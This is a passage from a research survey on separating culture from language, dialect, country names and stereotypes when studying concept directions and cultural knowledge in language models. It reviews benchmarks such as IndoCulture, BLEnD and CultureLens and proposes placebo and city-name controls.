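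The differences are also hard to measure. The real populations' answers mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that matches one country will tend to match the others too. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that a model's answers to different wordings of the same topics agreed with one another less than repeated samples of human respondents did. The best agreement between a model and any population was only about 0.4. Models' consistency across wordings predicted their agreement with the surveys better than their skill in the language did.

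Because of the leaning toward the United States, an experiment that used English text naming no country as a baseline for English text about India would partly be comparing the United States with India. Naming a country in every condition would be better. Other shared languages may have different defaults. In Portuguese, none of the six models agreed more with the United States than with Brazil and Portugal.

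### Dialect

The best evidence on dialect comes from a dataset that varies dialect within the same country. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic and the local dialect. The model must choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. Native speakers revised the drafts, translated them into dialect and matched the options in length and style, so the two versions of each conversation should have the same content.

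The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect | Standard Arabic, country named | Dialect, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 76.3 |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 39.1 | 35.0 | 61.8 | 53.4 |

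SILMA-9B, a model built for Arabic, scored 6.7 points lower after a switch to dialect, while naming the region and country made almost no difference. If an experiment compared Egyptians writing in Egyptian Arabic with Moroccans writing in Moroccan Arabic, the effect of dialect on this model could easily exceed any effect of country. GPT-5 showed no such drop, but researchers cannot extract directions from it because OpenAI does not provide access to its activations.

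The loss seems to come mainly from difficulty reading dialect rather than from missing cultural knowledge. Al Kautsar and colleagues separated conversations about customs specific to one country from the rest. Gemma 2 9B scored about 6 points lower in dialect on both groups, while SILMA-9B had a larger drop on the conversations that were not country-specific (7.8 points, compared with 5.2). The dialect also seems to have given the models little information about the country, because naming the country helped nearly as much in dialect as in standard Arabic.

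With this dataset, studies of concept directions could change the dialect while keeping the country the same. A researcher could extract one direction from conversations set in Egypt in standard Arabic and another from the same conversations in Egyptian Arabic. The difference between the two directions estimates the effect of dialect. The difference between the directions for Egypt and Morocco, with both in standard Arabic, estimates the effect of country. *MuDRiC* (2025) provides another control by translating common-sense sentences from standard Arabic into several dialects. A direction that separates sensible from nonsensical statements should have little to do with national customs, so if it changes between dialects, encoding is the likely cause.

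Dialect also affects how people label texts. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) cites two studies in which Arabic speakers judged hate speech more harshly and were worse at recognizing sarcasm when the text was in a dialect they did not speak. A politeness direction for Morocco could therefore be wrong if Egyptians decided which Moroccan sentences were polite. Labelers need to speak the dialect of the country whose texts they label.

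### Spelling, mixed languages, names and the amount of text

Spelling is easy to control in English because a researcher can convert every sentence to one standard, but Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. In the conversations used by Al Kautsar and colleagues, the dialect versions had fewer words overall than the standard Arabic versions but about 40% more distinct words, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of standard spelling. A word spelled in different ways may also split into different tokens. To avoid this, writers can agree on spelling rules before they start, or the researcher can use standard Arabic for every country.

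Speakers may also mix languages. An Indian writer might use Hindi words in an English sentence, which would bring some of the encoding of Hindi into the English condition. Editors can remove such words, but some of them name the custom being studied. The *pupuik*, a musical instrument from West Sumatra in Indonesia, has a name so close to the Indonesian word for fertilizer that Google Translate translated it as "fertilizer". A better solution is to extract the direction twice, once with the local words and once with short descriptions in their place. If the two directions agree, the form of the words did not cause the result.

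Personal names can suggest a country even when the rest of the text is identical. If a fair and an unfair sentence both mention Priya, the name's effect on the model's average state cancels. But the name may also lead the model to apply Indian norms of fairness, which could change the concept direction. Using roles such as "the older brother" avoids this. Rotating the same set of names through all the countries is more work but lets the researcher measure the names' effect.

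The amount of text about each place is the hardest of these factors to control, because the researcher cannot change the model's training data. In *IndoCulture*, Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) tested models on customs from eleven Indonesian provinces, with every question in Indonesian, and found large differences between provinces. On questions specific to one province, with the province named, GPT-4 scored 89% for Bali and 82% for West Java, but only 64% for West Sumatra and 63% for East Java. The researchers think more text may exist about Bali, a popular tourist destination, and West Java, which is close to the capital.

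If the training data contain little about a province, its fairness direction could look unusual even if people there think about fairness much as others do. Correcting for extraction noise would not solve this, because the same gaps in the data would affect every extraction. Researchers can choose places that the training data probably cover about equally well. They can also extract a control direction for each place, such as one separating true from false statements about its rivers and roads. If the places rank in the same order by how far their control directions diverge as by how far their fairness directions do, the amount of text is a more likely explanation than local ideas of fairness.

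### Datasets that keep to one standard language

*IndoCulture* is well suited to same-language contrasts. Its 2,429 items come from 22 writers who had each lived in the province they wrote about for at least ten years, and the researchers corrected wording that came from dialects or regional languages. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations, only one of which fits local custom. One item from North Sumatra, for example, tests knowledge of the custom that two people whose mothers have the same surname may not marry. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes *IndoCulture* as the most comprehensive current benchmark of Indonesian culture.

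The closest Arabic equivalent is ArabCulture, the source of the conversations that Al Kautsar and colleagues used. It has 3,482 questions from 13 countries, all in Modern Standard Arabic. Some other Arabic datasets do not distinguish between countries. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* criticizes one set of answers that fits some countries, mostly in the Gulf, but is wrong for others.

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers many more languages and marks some regional varieties, such as Brazilian Portuguese. One part has 100 examples in each of 136 varieties, written by speakers for their own communities. Another has 103 questions with as little cultural content as possible, translated into 131 varieties. Where a regional variety appears in both parts, the translated questions could show how much of a difference comes from the variety alone. But 100 examples per variety is a small number for extracting a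 direction.

A model's score on questions about a country may reflect things that aren't specific to that country. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models on cultural questions from one Arab country and tested them on questions from all 13. Training SILMA-9B on Jordanian questions raised its multiple-choice score by 1.1 points for Jordan, but by 5.9 for Morocco and 6.4 for Palestine. Training it on Libyan questions lowered its scores for every country, most of all for Libya. Much of what the model learned must therefore have been unrelated to the country it was trained on, perhaps the format of the test.

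### Directions for countries and directions for concepts

Some steering studies use one vector for all countries that share a language, which rules out a same-language contrast. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Spain, Mexico and Ecuador share a Spanish vector, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia share an English one. The authors acknowledge that this conflates language with culture and misses regional variation.

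Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, extracted separate vectors for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, where English is an official language. They used 200 English sentences about each country, each paired with a sentence about a Western counterpart. They added each vector to the activations of Gemma 4 31B while the model completed prompts that named none of the four countries.

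At the strength that worked best for each country, 68% to 89% of outputs matched the intended country, compared with 4% to 8% for random vectors. An output counted as a match if either a list of keywords or a model acting as judge linked it to the country. When both had to agree, the rates were 44% to 62%. For a prompt about the nickname of the national football team, each of the four vectors produced the correct nickname for its country's team. All the text was in English, so differences between languages cannot explain the vectors' different effects.

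The vectors were not completely specific to their countries. At a moderate strength, the vector for Ghana produced Nigerian content as often as Ghanaian content (39% each). Said and Shock mentioned shared cultural content as a possible reason but did not test it. Nigeria's larger presence in English text could also have contributed.

Like the steering vectors of Veselovsky and colleagues, these vectors describe a change in the average state m, not in a concept direction. No published study seems to have extracted the direction for a concept such as fairness separately for several countries that share a language.

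Said and Shock compared a single contrast across languages within one country. Sentences about African and Western cities, foods, languages and landmarks were translated into several languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, which are widely spoken in Nigeria. The direction from Western to African content was then extracted in each language. The directions for Yoruba and Igbo, which belong to the same language family, agreed more closely with each other than with the one for Hausa in eleven of the twelve layers examined. The average difference in cosine was 0.116. Nationality cannot explain this, but the result does not isolate language, because Hausa speakers live mostly in the north of Nigeria and Yoruba and Igbo speakers live mostly in the south, and the regions differ in religion and custom.

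The existing datasets would allow a first attempt at the missing experiment. A researcher could use the correct continuations in *IndoCulture* as positive texts and the incorrect ones as negative texts to extract a direction for "appropriate by local custom" in each province. All the texts would be in standard Indonesian, and the two texts in each pair would have the same opening sentence. Each province has between 103 and 299 items, so extraction noise would be substantial. The researcher would therefore need to compare the differences between provinces with those between random halves of the items from one province.

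## Naming a country or persona within one language

The items in *IndoCulture* concern different customs for each province, so directions for Bali and West Sumatra could differ just because their sentences differ. Country prompting avoids this by keeping the text the same and adding a country, as in "This interaction takes place in India", or a persona, as in "You are a person living in India".

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares several such prompts on survey questions. A generic prompt asks the model to answer as a human respondent, and a country prompt adds only the country. Persona prompts also describe the respondent's demographics or values. Given only a country's name, the model has to rely on associations it learned in training, which experiments on cultural content are meant to find. A persona that lists the respondent's values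 supplies much of that content in the prompt.

If every prompt is in English, the language part of a concept direction cancels, as in a same-language contrast. But the prompts now differ by a word. Let n(w) be the effect of the word w as a piece of text, including its length and how common it is. The difference between two directions is then

v("India") − v("the US") = b(India) − b(US) + n("India") − n("the US") + interactions + noise

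If each country always appears under the same name, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name (n) from the effect of the country (b), just as it cannot separate language from country when each language is paired with only one country. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that n can be large. Even a real effect of the country might reflect a few clichés about India, for example, rather than the norms of people who live there.

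### How naming a country changes a model's advice

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested country prompting on CultureLens, their benchmark of 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. They had a language model extract norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, and write a scenario for each norm without naming the country. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The norm in the Indonesian profile is to open gifts later.

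Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B each wrote advice for every scenario under eight conditions. One condition added nothing to the scenario. Six added the country, a relevant value (such as avoiding offense) or the norm itself, alone or in combination. The last named the country but stated the opposite of its norm. The table shows how often the advice matched the documented norm, as judged by two other models.

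| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |

Naming the country improved the models' advice most for countries outside the English-speaking world. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The name therefore lets the models apply norms that the prompt does not state.

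Naming a country also has an effect that does not depend on the model knowing that country's norms. It still added 13 to 17 points when the prompt stated the true norm. Almost all of this gain came from norms that go against the model's usual advice.

Naming the country had a similar effect when the prompt stated a false norm. It lowered the share of correct advice from 28.4% to 17.9% in Llama and from 25.7% to 17.1% in Gemma, but made little difference in Qwen. Naming the country seems to have made an unusual claim more believable, since it should have helped if the models had checked the claim against what they knew about the country. Part of b(India) may therefore be a readiness to accept any claim that people in India behave differently.

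The models retained their knowledge when the prompt contained a false norm. Among scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, it gave correct advice in only 25.5% when the prompt also contained a false norm. When Arif and colleagues blocked the model's access to the false norm while it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 88.9%. But Llama would have answered some of these scenarios correctly without being told the country, so not all of the recovered answers reflect knowledge about the country.

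### How far the name moves the activations

Arif and colleagues also recorded the activation in one layer of each model, at the position where the answer begins, with and without the country named. Naming the United States changed the activation least in all three models, which suggests that the models default to something close to a US context. Across the 75 countries, names that changed the activation more also tended to improve the advice more, with a correlation of 0.56 in Llama, 0.49 in Gemma and 0.65 in Qwen.

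Familiarity could explain part of this correlation. An unfamiliar name may move the activation further because it has more tokens or because it appears less often in the training data. The default advice also probably fits a less familiar country poorly, so naming that country can improve the advice more. The correlations remained at 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59 when the English-speaking countries were excluded, but the other countries also differ in familiarity. Adding an unrelated sentence, such as "This interaction takes place on a Tuesday", would show how far any addition moves the activation.

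To compare countries, the researchers averaged the activations for each country and measured the distances between the averages. For the 43 countries in the World Values Survey, these distances correlated with the survey distances at 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 27% of the variation. The scenarios also differ between countries, so two countries may look similar because their profiles discuss similar situations. Setting every scenario in every country would remove this problem.

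These measurements all concern the average state m, not a concept direction v. Researchers could also use CultureLens to study v, because each scenario comes with two opposed answers. For example, they could take the scenarios about humility, attach each answer in turn, and extract the direction from one kind of answer to the other, with and without the country named.

### Filtering out neurons that respond to the name

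Yamamoto and colleagues dealt with the name directly when they searched for neurons that help models answer cultural questions in English. They scored each neuron by

s = n · ∂P/∂n

where n is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The score estimates how much P would fall if the neuron were set to zero. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 0.8 and P rises by 0.05 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.04, so switching the neuron off should lower P by about four percentage points. They took each neuron's highest score over the tokens of a question and added up the scores over many questions, giving more weight to those that the model answered confidently. The questions came from BLEnD and covered food, work and sport in 16 countries.

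A neuron can score highly because it helps with multiple-choice questions of any kind. To correct for this, the researchers removed the questions, leaving only the answer options and format instructions, and recomputed the scores. They subtracted these scores from the original ones and kept the neurons with the highest resulting scores, at most 1% of the total.

Some of the remaining neurons might respond only to the country's name. To find these, the researchers used ChatGPT to write short passages, each with a question whose answer is a country named in the passage. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, only the company in one of them replies, and the question asks where he went. The model has to keep track of the name but needs no knowledge of the country. The researchers removed any neuron that scored in the top 1% on these passages.

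This filter made a large difference in two of the six models. Without it, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on a separate set of the passages from 100% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 100% to 0.13% in Phi-4. With it, the two models scored 96% and 100%, respectively. The other four models scored at least 98% with or without the filter. Researchers who omit the filter could therefore mistake a model's inability to read the word "Iran" for a loss of knowledge about Iran.

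The next table shows scores before and after the researchers switched off the neurons that passed both controls.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | 64.2 → 37.9 | 66.0 → 35.8 | 60.2 → 32.2 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 78.1 → 62.0 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 70.5 → 36.9 |
| Etiquette (NormAd) | 58.5 → 52.0 | 56.9 → 49.0 | 47.7 → 37.7 |
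| Predicting answers to the World Values Survey | 64.1 → 58.5 | 65.2 → 60.7 | 64.1 → 51.7 |
| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 79.7 → 75.1 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 76.7 → 52.0 |
| Recognizing paraphrases (MRPC) | 78.0 → 78.7 | 79.9 → 78.7 | 73.9 → 69.4 |

In Gemma and Qwen, scores fell much more on the tests of cultural knowledge than on the general tests, and switching off the same number of random neurons changed scores by a point or less. The BLEnD questions were about education, family and holidays, so the neurons also matter for topics that were not used to select them. In Llama, the score for general common sense fell by almost 25 points, so its neurons are not specific to culture.

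The evidence is weaker for values, which are closer to a concept like fairness than popular dishes are. When the neurons were switched off, Gemma and Qwen lost only 5 to 8 points on etiquette and the values survey, and two models not shown, Phi-4 and Falcon3 10B, scored slightly higher on the survey.

Yamamoto and colleagues also selected neurons for single countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico usually harmed answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The word "Mexico" cannot explain the effect on Spain. Stereotypes could still explain part of these results, because the passages remove neurons that track a country's name, not neurons that store stereotypes about it. If a stereotype is true, it counts as knowledge on a test of cultural knowledge.

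### When the model settles on a country

Yu, Arora and colleagues (*CulTrace*, 2026) studied what happens between a model's reading a country's name and giving an answer. They trained a decoder, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, for each layer of three small models. They asked the three models questions in English about ten cultures and gave the decoders the activations from an instruction after the question, so that the decoders could not simply read the country's name.

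One question was about snacks at shopping malls in South Korea. The decoders described a snack with cultural significance at layer 8, snacks in Japan at layers 10 to 14, Korean snacks at layer 18, and hotteok, the model's eventual answer, at layer 22. In all three models, the topic appeared first, then the country, then the answer.

The models identified some countries in later layers than others. On BLEnD questions, the right country first appeared in Llama 3.1 8B at an average layer of 12.8 for China, 13.2 for the United States and 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, the decoders often output a wider region, such as North Africa for Algeria, or a default country, usually Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B.

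The model appears to reach South Korea by way of Japan, which suggests that it retrieves associations and then narrows them down, rather than using the name only as a label. However, the decoders are also language models, and they might guess "Japan" when an activation contains little information about the country. As a check, Yu and colleagues showed that explanations decoded from cultural questions matched the models' own explanations better than those decoded from science questions or random noise. It would also help to count how often the decoders mention Japan when the activations come from science questions.

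The delay could make the results of an experiment on concept directions misleading. At layer 16 of Llama, naming China has usually taken effect, but naming Algeria has not. A fairness direction for Algeria might match the default one there simply because the layer is too early. Extracting directions at several layers would reveal this.

### A different position or a different direction

Naming a country can change a model's choices without changing its concept. Suppose that, with no country in the prompt, the average activations for fair and unfair texts are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The fairness direction v is then (10, 0), and the average state m, their midpoint, is (0, 0). Naming India could have either of these effects:

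| Effect of naming India | Fair texts | Unfair texts | Midpoint | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different position | (7, 2) | (−13, 2) | (−3, 2) | (10, 0) |
| Different direction | (7, 5) | (−13, −1) | (−3, 2) | (10, 3) |

The midpoint moves toward the unfair side by the same amount in both rows, so measuring the midpoint cannot distinguish them. The direction changes only in the second row, where its cosine with the original is about 0.96.

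Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) come close to separating culture from language in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They had a language model write dilemmas based on the World Values Survey. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the options are to support or oppose the policy. They added each option to the dilemma in turn, measured the difference in activations, and averaged it over many dilemmas. This gave one direction from traditional to secular values and another from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression.

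The researchers first extracted the directions from dilemmas that named no country. In one version of the experiment, they kept these directions and added a prompt about Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam only when they steered the model. In the other, they added the country prompt to both sides of every pair and extracted the directions again. The two versions should steer the model in much the same way if the country prompt changes only the model's position, but not if it changes the direction.

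The two versions gave similar results in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but different results for each country in Qwen3 4B. This suggests that Gemma uses much the same value directions for all four countries and that Qwen may not. The agreement in Llama is less informative, because steering had little effect on that model in either version.

The result for Qwen is only weak evidence of a divergent direction. Dang and colleagues compared the models' choices after steering, but it would be more direct to measure the cosine between the two sets of directions and repeat the extractions to estimate the noise. Their country prompt for these comparisons also gave a full profile, with national survey averages put into words and a common local name. The direction in Qwen may therefore have changed because of the values in the profile rather than anything the model already associated with Vietnam.

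The two value directions also overlapped. Steering along one moved the models' choices on the other by 72% to 81% as much, depending on the model. The two sets of values are also correlated among real countries (0.47), so the overlap may partly reflect how people's values are related. Still, a shift along one direction cannot be attributed to a single value.

### Stereotypes as a rival explanation

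A stereotype of a country and real knowledge of it often predict the same answer, so they are easiest to tell apart where the country's popular image disagrees with what its people report. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight large models a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, with and without a prompt naming one of six countries, and compared the answers with his published national scores.

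Naming a country brought the scores of seven of the eight models closer to the named countries' real scores overall. When the models were prompted for Japan, however, their answers were surprisingly strict about following company rules and placed so little importance on free time that their indulgence scores fell below Japan's real one. These answers look like a caricature of the Japanese office worker.

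When prompted for France, every model gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. Compared with no country prompt, the models' total distance from France increased by 13.6%, while their distance from the United States fell by 11.5%. These results suggest another kind of simplification, in which naming France evokes a generic Western country, much as the decoders in *CulTrace* output North Africa before Algeria. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports homogeneity and cultural stereotyping in stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for different countries.

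An answer can look stereotyped without coming from a stereotype. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that the wording of the prompt and the generation settings also affect the results, and that writing an answer is harder than choosing between answers. Poor performance may therefore reflect the task. For example, a model may encode several facts about weddings in Peru but still write about the most famous one.

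A country's name can also evoke an attitude toward its government. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute, such as one where a country shot down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They swapped the countries' roles to balance the test. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B favored China at odds of about 18 to 1, while the base version, which had only been pretrained, was close to neutral. If naming China changes a fairness direction in a chat model, the cause may therefore be the developer's later training rather than Chinese norms. Extracting the same direction from the base version would help check this.

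### Placebo prompts

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with prompts that included either culturally relevant or irrelevant details about a person. The irrelevant details served as a placebo, which in medicine is used to measure how much patients improve without the active ingredient. The questions came from two datasets that should depend on culture and two that should not, including MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

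If country prompting works as intended, only the relevant details should matter, and only for the cultural questions. In Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, relevant and arbitrary details both significantly changed the answers, on cultural and non-cultural datasets alike. GPT-4 was the exception. The researchers call the effect of arbitrary words a placebo effect and argue that control experiments need to be rethought.

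The more cautious published version of the paper limits the doubt about cultural prompting to models that are not stable enough when arbitrary details change. It also reports that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain many culturally sensitive questions. A change in answers on those datasets is therefore not always a placebo effect, but the presence of these questions does not explain why irrelevant details had an effect.

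Later evidence is more mixed. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) had models rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. The prompts gave the model either an age, gender or race, or a placebo such as "you are an annotator who lives in house number 5". Some placebos changed the ratings at least as much as the demographic details did. But the demographic changes followed a pattern, while the placebo changes did not differ notably from one placebo to another. The size of a change is therefore poor evidence that a model has responded to culture, and a consistent change in one direction is better evidence.

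Placebos are still needed with more capable models. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant attributes, such as names or colors, often lowered performance even in the largest models it tested. Attempts to correct this helped the most capable models but often failed in smaller ones, the kind researchers usually use to study activations. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes an earlier assessment that most persona research does not systematically separate relevant attributes from irrelevant ones.

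### Controls for a study of concept directions

These controls would be easy to add to the experiment on dividing an inheritance. The researcher would add one sentence to every text, both fair and unfair, and extract the fairness direction again.

| Added sentence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "The family lives in India." | The country together with its name |
| "The family lives in house number 5." | The effect of any added sentence |
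| "The family lives in Drethia." | The effect of an unfamiliar place |
| "The family lives in Jaipur." | The country without its name |
| "The family is Indian." | The country in different words |

If naming India lowers the cosine with the original direction to 0.90 and adding a house number as a placebo lowers it to 0.91, almost none of the change is specific to India. The placebo is a stricter baseline than repeated extraction from the same texts because it includes the effect of adding words.

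An invented country tests whether the model changes its concept for any unfamiliar place, which is plausible because the CultureLens models readily accepted unusual norms. But the invented name itself can affect the result. Bladon and Bent repeated their test with eight invented countries, four of which had names that suggested a region. Qwen most favored the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favored the English-sounding Bretherland. Mistral 7B most favored Bretherland, but this result is less reliable because the model gave little probability to either permitted answer in English. A study should use several names without an obvious origin, such as Drethia or Terluna, and check that they give similar directions.

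Implying a country by naming one of its cities separates the effect of the country from the effect of its name. If "India" and "Jaipur" change the direction in the same way, the word "India" cannot be the cause. Several cities would be better than one, because Jaipur has associations of its own, such as palaces and tourism. This control does not rule out stereotypes, since a city can evoke them too.

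Using several wordings helps prevent results that depend on one particular phrasing. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) reported that wording strongly affected demographic prompting across seven datasets. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt. They differ in how they assign the role, for example through "You are a..." or an interview, and in whether they state the group or only suggest it with a name such as Ms. Garcia. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) runs each of its 23 models with two differently structured prompts and also without a demographic profile.

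When Arif and colleagues put the sentence stating a false norm before the one naming the country instead of after it, the share of correct advice rose by 21 to 33 percentage points, more than naming the country had added in the main experiment. To count as a country effect, a change in a concept direction should therefore be larger than the differences between wordings for the same country, and it should point the same way in every wording.

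Changing a persona's nationality may also change what the model assumes about the person's income, religion or age. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows that changing one attribute can affect choices that depend on another when the prompt leaves the other unstated. Stating the other attributes may help, but a model that follows a persona does not necessarily hold them fixed. To check for this, a researcher comparing an Indian farmer with an American one could also extract a direction for wealth under both personas. If that direction, or the model's position on it, changes as much as it does for fairness, the model may be responding to each farmer's assumed wealth.

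## Test items written from within a culture

Adding a country's name to a fixed set of texts tests only the situations that the researcher chose to include. For example, naming India in texts about fairness does not test caste if none of the texts mention it. Culturally grounded items can fill this gap because people write them from the practices of one place instead of translating them from elsewhere. But Indian items about caste and American items about race could give different fairness directions just because the topics differ. Local items also contain local names, and some items are harder for a model to understand than others. Researchers therefore have to rule out differences in topic, names and difficulty before concluding that the concept itself differs.

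### Shared questions with local answers

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to collect local knowledge that could be compared across countries. At least two native annotators from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, including food, family and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. They turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and replaced "your country" with each country's name. Native speakers translated the questions into the local languages.

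Five people from each place then answered every question. They had lived there for more than half their lives, with some exceptions for North Korea. They could give up to three short answers or say that the question did not apply to their culture. On average, 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer, so local people often disagree about what is typical.

This method corrects the main fault of translated items, because Ethiopians supply the answers for Ethiopia. But it also limits what the questions can cover. *IndoCulture* allows customs found in only one province, so some of its items have no match in the other provinces. Researchers can use such items to compare averages over different sets of texts, but not to compare the same item in two places. *BLEnD* keeps its questions matched by leaving out practices that belong to a single country, which translated items also tend to miss.

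Matching the questions across countries does not make the answers comparable. On BLEnD's short-answer questions, the average score across the models tested was 79% for the United States in English and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Using the answers to extract a concept direction would create another problem, because the wrong options in the multiple-choice version are answers from other countries. A direction from wrong to right answers would therefore point toward Ethiopian foods and sports in the Ethiopian items and toward Greek ones in the Greek items. The two directions would differ even if the model represented "customary here" as a single concept. Later work can also reintroduce translation, as when Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate BLEnD questions into additional languages.

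### Features that distinguish 22 countries

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for representations of culture inside models using a set of 4,334 English statements about 22 countries. About half came from CANDLE, an existing collection of statements about cultural practices. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to choose lesser-known facts and avoid naming countries, nationalities, cities and landmarks.

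The researchers ran the statements through three models, including Gemma 2 9B, and analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few interpretable features, much as transcoders do with a layer's computation. To find the features most closely tied to particular countries, they computed each feature's mutual information with the country label:

I = Σ P(a, c) · log [P(a, c) / (P(a) · P(c))]

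Here a is the feature's activation, c is the country, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero if the activation does not help one guess the country.

Any clue to the country raises a feature's score on this measure, whether the clue is a norm or a name. Suppose that all 22 countries have the same number of statements, and that one feature detects the word "India", which appears in half of the Indian statements and nowhere else. Its mutual information is about 0.111 bits. A feature for an Indian custom that comes up in one Indian statement in twenty, and in no others, has only about 0.010 bits, so it would rank far lower.

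Country names stayed in the data when Khanuja and colleagues selected their features. Every CANDLE statement contains the name of its country or a variant such as "American". They recognized this problem, and adding statements from GPT-4.1 reduced it. In Gemma 2 2B, 14.11% of the features selected with CANDLE alone were in the first layer examined, compared with 0.17% for the combined data. But the features they list for Gemma 2 9B still include detectors for the words "Indian" and "American".

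For one separate test only, a language model rewrote the statements without country names, nationalities or place names, and a probe had to identify the country from the activations. The probe's macro-F1 was 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. For each country, this score combines the share of the country's statements that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses for that country that are right, and then averages the results over countries. A perfect score was impossible, because some statements, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit many countries.

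However, the rewritten sentences still name dishes. One example in the instructions changes a sentence about Italy to "Gelato is a must-try dessert, and it is delicious." A probe can connect gelato with Italy without any information about Italian norms. Khanuja and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do with the words alone, so we don't know how much the dish names contribute to the probe's accuracy. They may contribute a lot, since the probe scored above 30% even in the earliest layers, where activations still depend mostly on individual words.

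The selected features also suggest that topics matter a great deal. Cuisine features distinguish France, Italy, Spain, India, Turkey and Mexico, and a feature for olives and olive oil is shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The features specific to Russia mostly concern sanctions and international relations, which are topics in writing about Russia rather than Russian customs. To look for something more general than topic, a researcher could train the probe on statements about food and test it on statements about etiquette, where features for particular foods would not help.

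The features affect what a model writes. In Gemma 2 9B, two models acting as judges compared steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. On cultural faithfulness, they preferred the steered text in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. But the researchers had set the steering strength for each country so that the steered texts' cultural score exceeded the score for naming the country, which favored steering. Steering also produced rarer cultural references, though a recipe for an obscure dish would count as one. These results show that the features carry information about countries, but not that they change a concept such as politeness.

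### Keeping the topic fixed but changing the name

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, controlled for topic by using the same questions for every country. Their questions covered 14 cultures and came from BLEnD, an etiquette benchmark and two opinion surveys. They gave each feature two scores for a culture C:

specificity = μ(C) − average of μ over the other cultures

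injection = μ(C) − μ(no culture)

Here μ is the feature's average activation, and the "no culture" condition uses the same questions without any cultural information. A feature for sports should have a low injection score, because it is active whether or not a question about sports mentions a country. Zou and colleagues looked for features that scored highly on both measures.

When the question stays fixed and the country's name changes, however, a feature that only detects the name will also score highly on both. Zou and colleagues argue that their features are more abstract, because the same ones respond to paraphrases and to fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions. But all their published example paraphrases keep the country's name. In the last layers, the top five features for a culture in questions overlapped by about 25% with the top five in fill-in-the-blank sentences, which corresponds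 to two shared features out of eight distinct ones. Features for the name could account for both of the shared ones.

The country's name could also explain the study's most striking result. Switching off the ten highest-ranked features in layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 0.57 to 0.31, while switching off random features made little difference. One question asks for the most famous traditional sport in the UK and offers ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling. A model that could not tell which country the question was about would have to guess, and about a quarter of its guesses would be right. Yamamoto and colleagues saw a similar loss in two models until they filtered out neurons that track country names. It would be useful to check these features with their test passages.

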